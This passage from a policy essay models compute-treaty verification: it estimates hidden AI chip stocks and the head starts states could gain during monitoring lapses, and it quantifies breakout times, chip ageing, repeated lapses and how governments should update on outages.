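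A best estimate can also be far off when the hidden stock is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that two independent analyses both put China's total at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but it treats the figure as reliable only to within an order of magnitude, because too little is known about smuggling and about the foreign chips that Chinese companies use remotely. A breakout time calculated from such a figure could be ten times too long.

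Governments still need single figures for some purposes, such as deciding how many inspectors to hire. A best estimate does little harm when all the plausible answers lead to the same decision. For the run of 10^26 FLOP, the average is about 1,454 days and the shortest of the three times is 975 days. A government that needs 100 days to respond can treat these alike.

Worst-case planning avoids the problem of averages and suits an opponent who acts deliberately. A state that planned the lapse would probably have used as many chips as it could for as long as it could, so any violation was quite likely a large one. The head start also has a firm ceiling of about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 100% utilisation, which doesn't depend on anyone's view of the host state's honesty.

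An innocent host state can never rule out the worst case. If other governments treat every 30-day lapse at the store as a completed violation, a state that left its chips alone ends up no better off than one that ran them day and night, and it has less reason to behave well next time. Those governments can reduce this problem by strengthening their defences as though the head start existed while imposing only the penalties that the evidence supports.

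I find no comparable answer for the hidden stock, which has no firm upper limit. If an analyst assumes 2,000 hidden chips, someone can always ask why not 20,000, or why not a secret factory. At some point the worst case becomes so bad that no agreement could be safe, and the estimate no longer helps anyone choose between agreements.

A full distribution gives every plausible value with its probability. For the run of 10^25 FLOP, the analyst would report about a 95% chance of 146 days and up to a 5% chance that the run is already complete. For the hidden stock, the analyst could follow Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips, which would put the median at about a third of China's total computing capacity. If a government gathered all those chips in one cluster, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take between about two and ten days, based on the estimate's 90% range. In practice the chips belong to many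 different owners, so this example shows only how the uncertainty carries through the formula.

Such ranges can be too wide to be of much use. CNAS (2025) estimates that chips smuggled in 2024 made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a median of 10%. More seriously, the probabilities may be little better than guesses. The 5% in the example depends on a prior that both the ally and the rival would reject. Each could publish a careful-looking distribution that supported what it already wanted to do.

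A distribution does at least show where the governments disagree. They can agree on how likely each violation is to produce a clean result, then state their priors separately and see which decisions depend on them. Suppose a government would lose 100 units from a violation, and could prevent the loss by giving up one unit for extra monitoring. The monitoring is worthwhile if the chance of a violation exceeds 1%. The government at 5.2% and the rival at 37% would want it, but the ally at 0.5% would not. If leaving the agreement would also prevent the loss but meant giving up 20 units, only the rival would leave. The two more suspicious governments can therefore agree on extra monitoring without first agreeing on how likely a violation is.

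Governments should probably treat the two unknowns differently. For the head start, they can use the physical ceiling when they prepare and a probability when they decide on penalties. For the hidden stock, they need a distribution and should state how far into its tail they are willing to plan, such as up to the size they think the stock has only a 5% chance of exceeding. They should also say what that limit leaves out, because the plan would still be expected to fail in one case out of 20.

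### What fades as the chips age

Hidden chips gradually lose value. Some will fail, and a secret site may have trouble getting spare parts. If 5% fail each year, about 1,630 of 2,000 chips will still work after four years. Those will have fallen behind newer models, but age alone does not soon make chips useless. IFP, an American think tank, reports that companies have used past generations of AI chips to train frontier models for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on chips of the H100's generation, which Nvidia had already replaced.

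How much the hidden chips matter also depends on whether frontier training runs keep growing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the computation used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. If that continued, a hidden stock that could match a frontier training run today could supply only about 6% of the computation used in a frontier run two years later. But an agreement that caps training runs is meant to stop this growth, which would preserve the value of hidden chips. With a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP, 2,000 working chips would take as long to exceed the cap in 2030 as they would now.

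The same is true of a head start, because stored weights do not wear out. A prohibited model that the state finished during the lapse will be exactly as capable in ten years, and it becomes harmless only if permitted models overtake it. That would never happen under a fixed cap, but *AI 2040* has both countries raise the permitted level of capability together, so an old secret model might lose its importance within a few years.

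An unfinished head start loses some of its value if training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a quarter in two years. The head start would still cover a tenth of a run that once needed 10^26 FLOP, but the hidden chips could now redo that tenth in about 37 days instead of 150. Other governments would not benefit, because the state's whole project would also take a quarter of the time.

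A copied chip layout loses value as designers move on to new generations, though it might stay useful for longer to a state with old factories.

Other governments should grow more confident about what the host state did only if they gain evidence as time passes. Silence counts as evidence if a violation would probably have come out. Suppose a witness or document has a 20% chance each year of exposing secret use. After five years without exposure, the probability of temporary use falls from 5.2% to about 1.8%. If the yearly chance of exposure is 2%, the probability falls only to 4.8%. The 2% chance may be more realistic, because secret use of chips that never left their racks would involve few people.

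### How repeated lapses add up

Suppose the store has five 30-day lapses over several years, each followed by a clean recount. The risk of lasting removal does not grow much, because each recount tests the whole store again and would probably expose fakes that an earlier one missed.

The risk of secret use grows with each lapse, because a recount doesn't reduce the risk from earlier ones. If each lapse carried an independent 5% chance of secret use, the chance that it happened at least once would be about 23% after five lapses and 40% after ten.

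The lapses are probably not independent. A government that cheated once and got away with it would be likely to cheat again, and one that chose not to cheat the first time might keep complying. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that the state cheats every time and a 95% chance that it never does. The chance of any violation then stays at 5%, but after five lapses the violation would be five times as large. A cheating state would have about 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP by then, which would cut its breakout time for 10^26 FLOP from 1,463 days to about 713, and after ten lapses it would have finished the run.

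| After five lapses | Chance of any secret use | Chance that the state used the chips every time |
|---|---|---|
| Each lapse independent | 23% | About 1 in 3 million |
| State always cheats or never does | 5% | 5% |

Both assumptions give the same average head start, about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. An analyst who reports only the average would miss a difference that might change how governments respond. Small, scattered violations might justify better meters, while a 5% chance of a sustained secret programme might justify moving the chips to another country.

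A series of lapses is also evidence about whether the state is a violator. If a violator is three times as likely as an honest state to let monitoring fail, one lapse triples the odds that the state is a violator, and five multiply them by 243. An initial probability of 1% would rise to 71%. This calculation assumes that the five lapses had separate causes. If one faulty type of camera caused them all, the remedy is to buy a different type, and the lapses are closer to a single piece of evidence.

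Short outages should be counted in the same way. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips need about 70 hours to complete 10^24 FLOP, so a single seven-hour outage could not cover a prohibited run, but ten could, because developers can save a partly trained model and resume training later. If an agreement ignored every outage shorter than a day, inspectors would miss such a run. They should therefore keep a running total of unmonitored chip-hours for each state, and a clean recount should not reset it.
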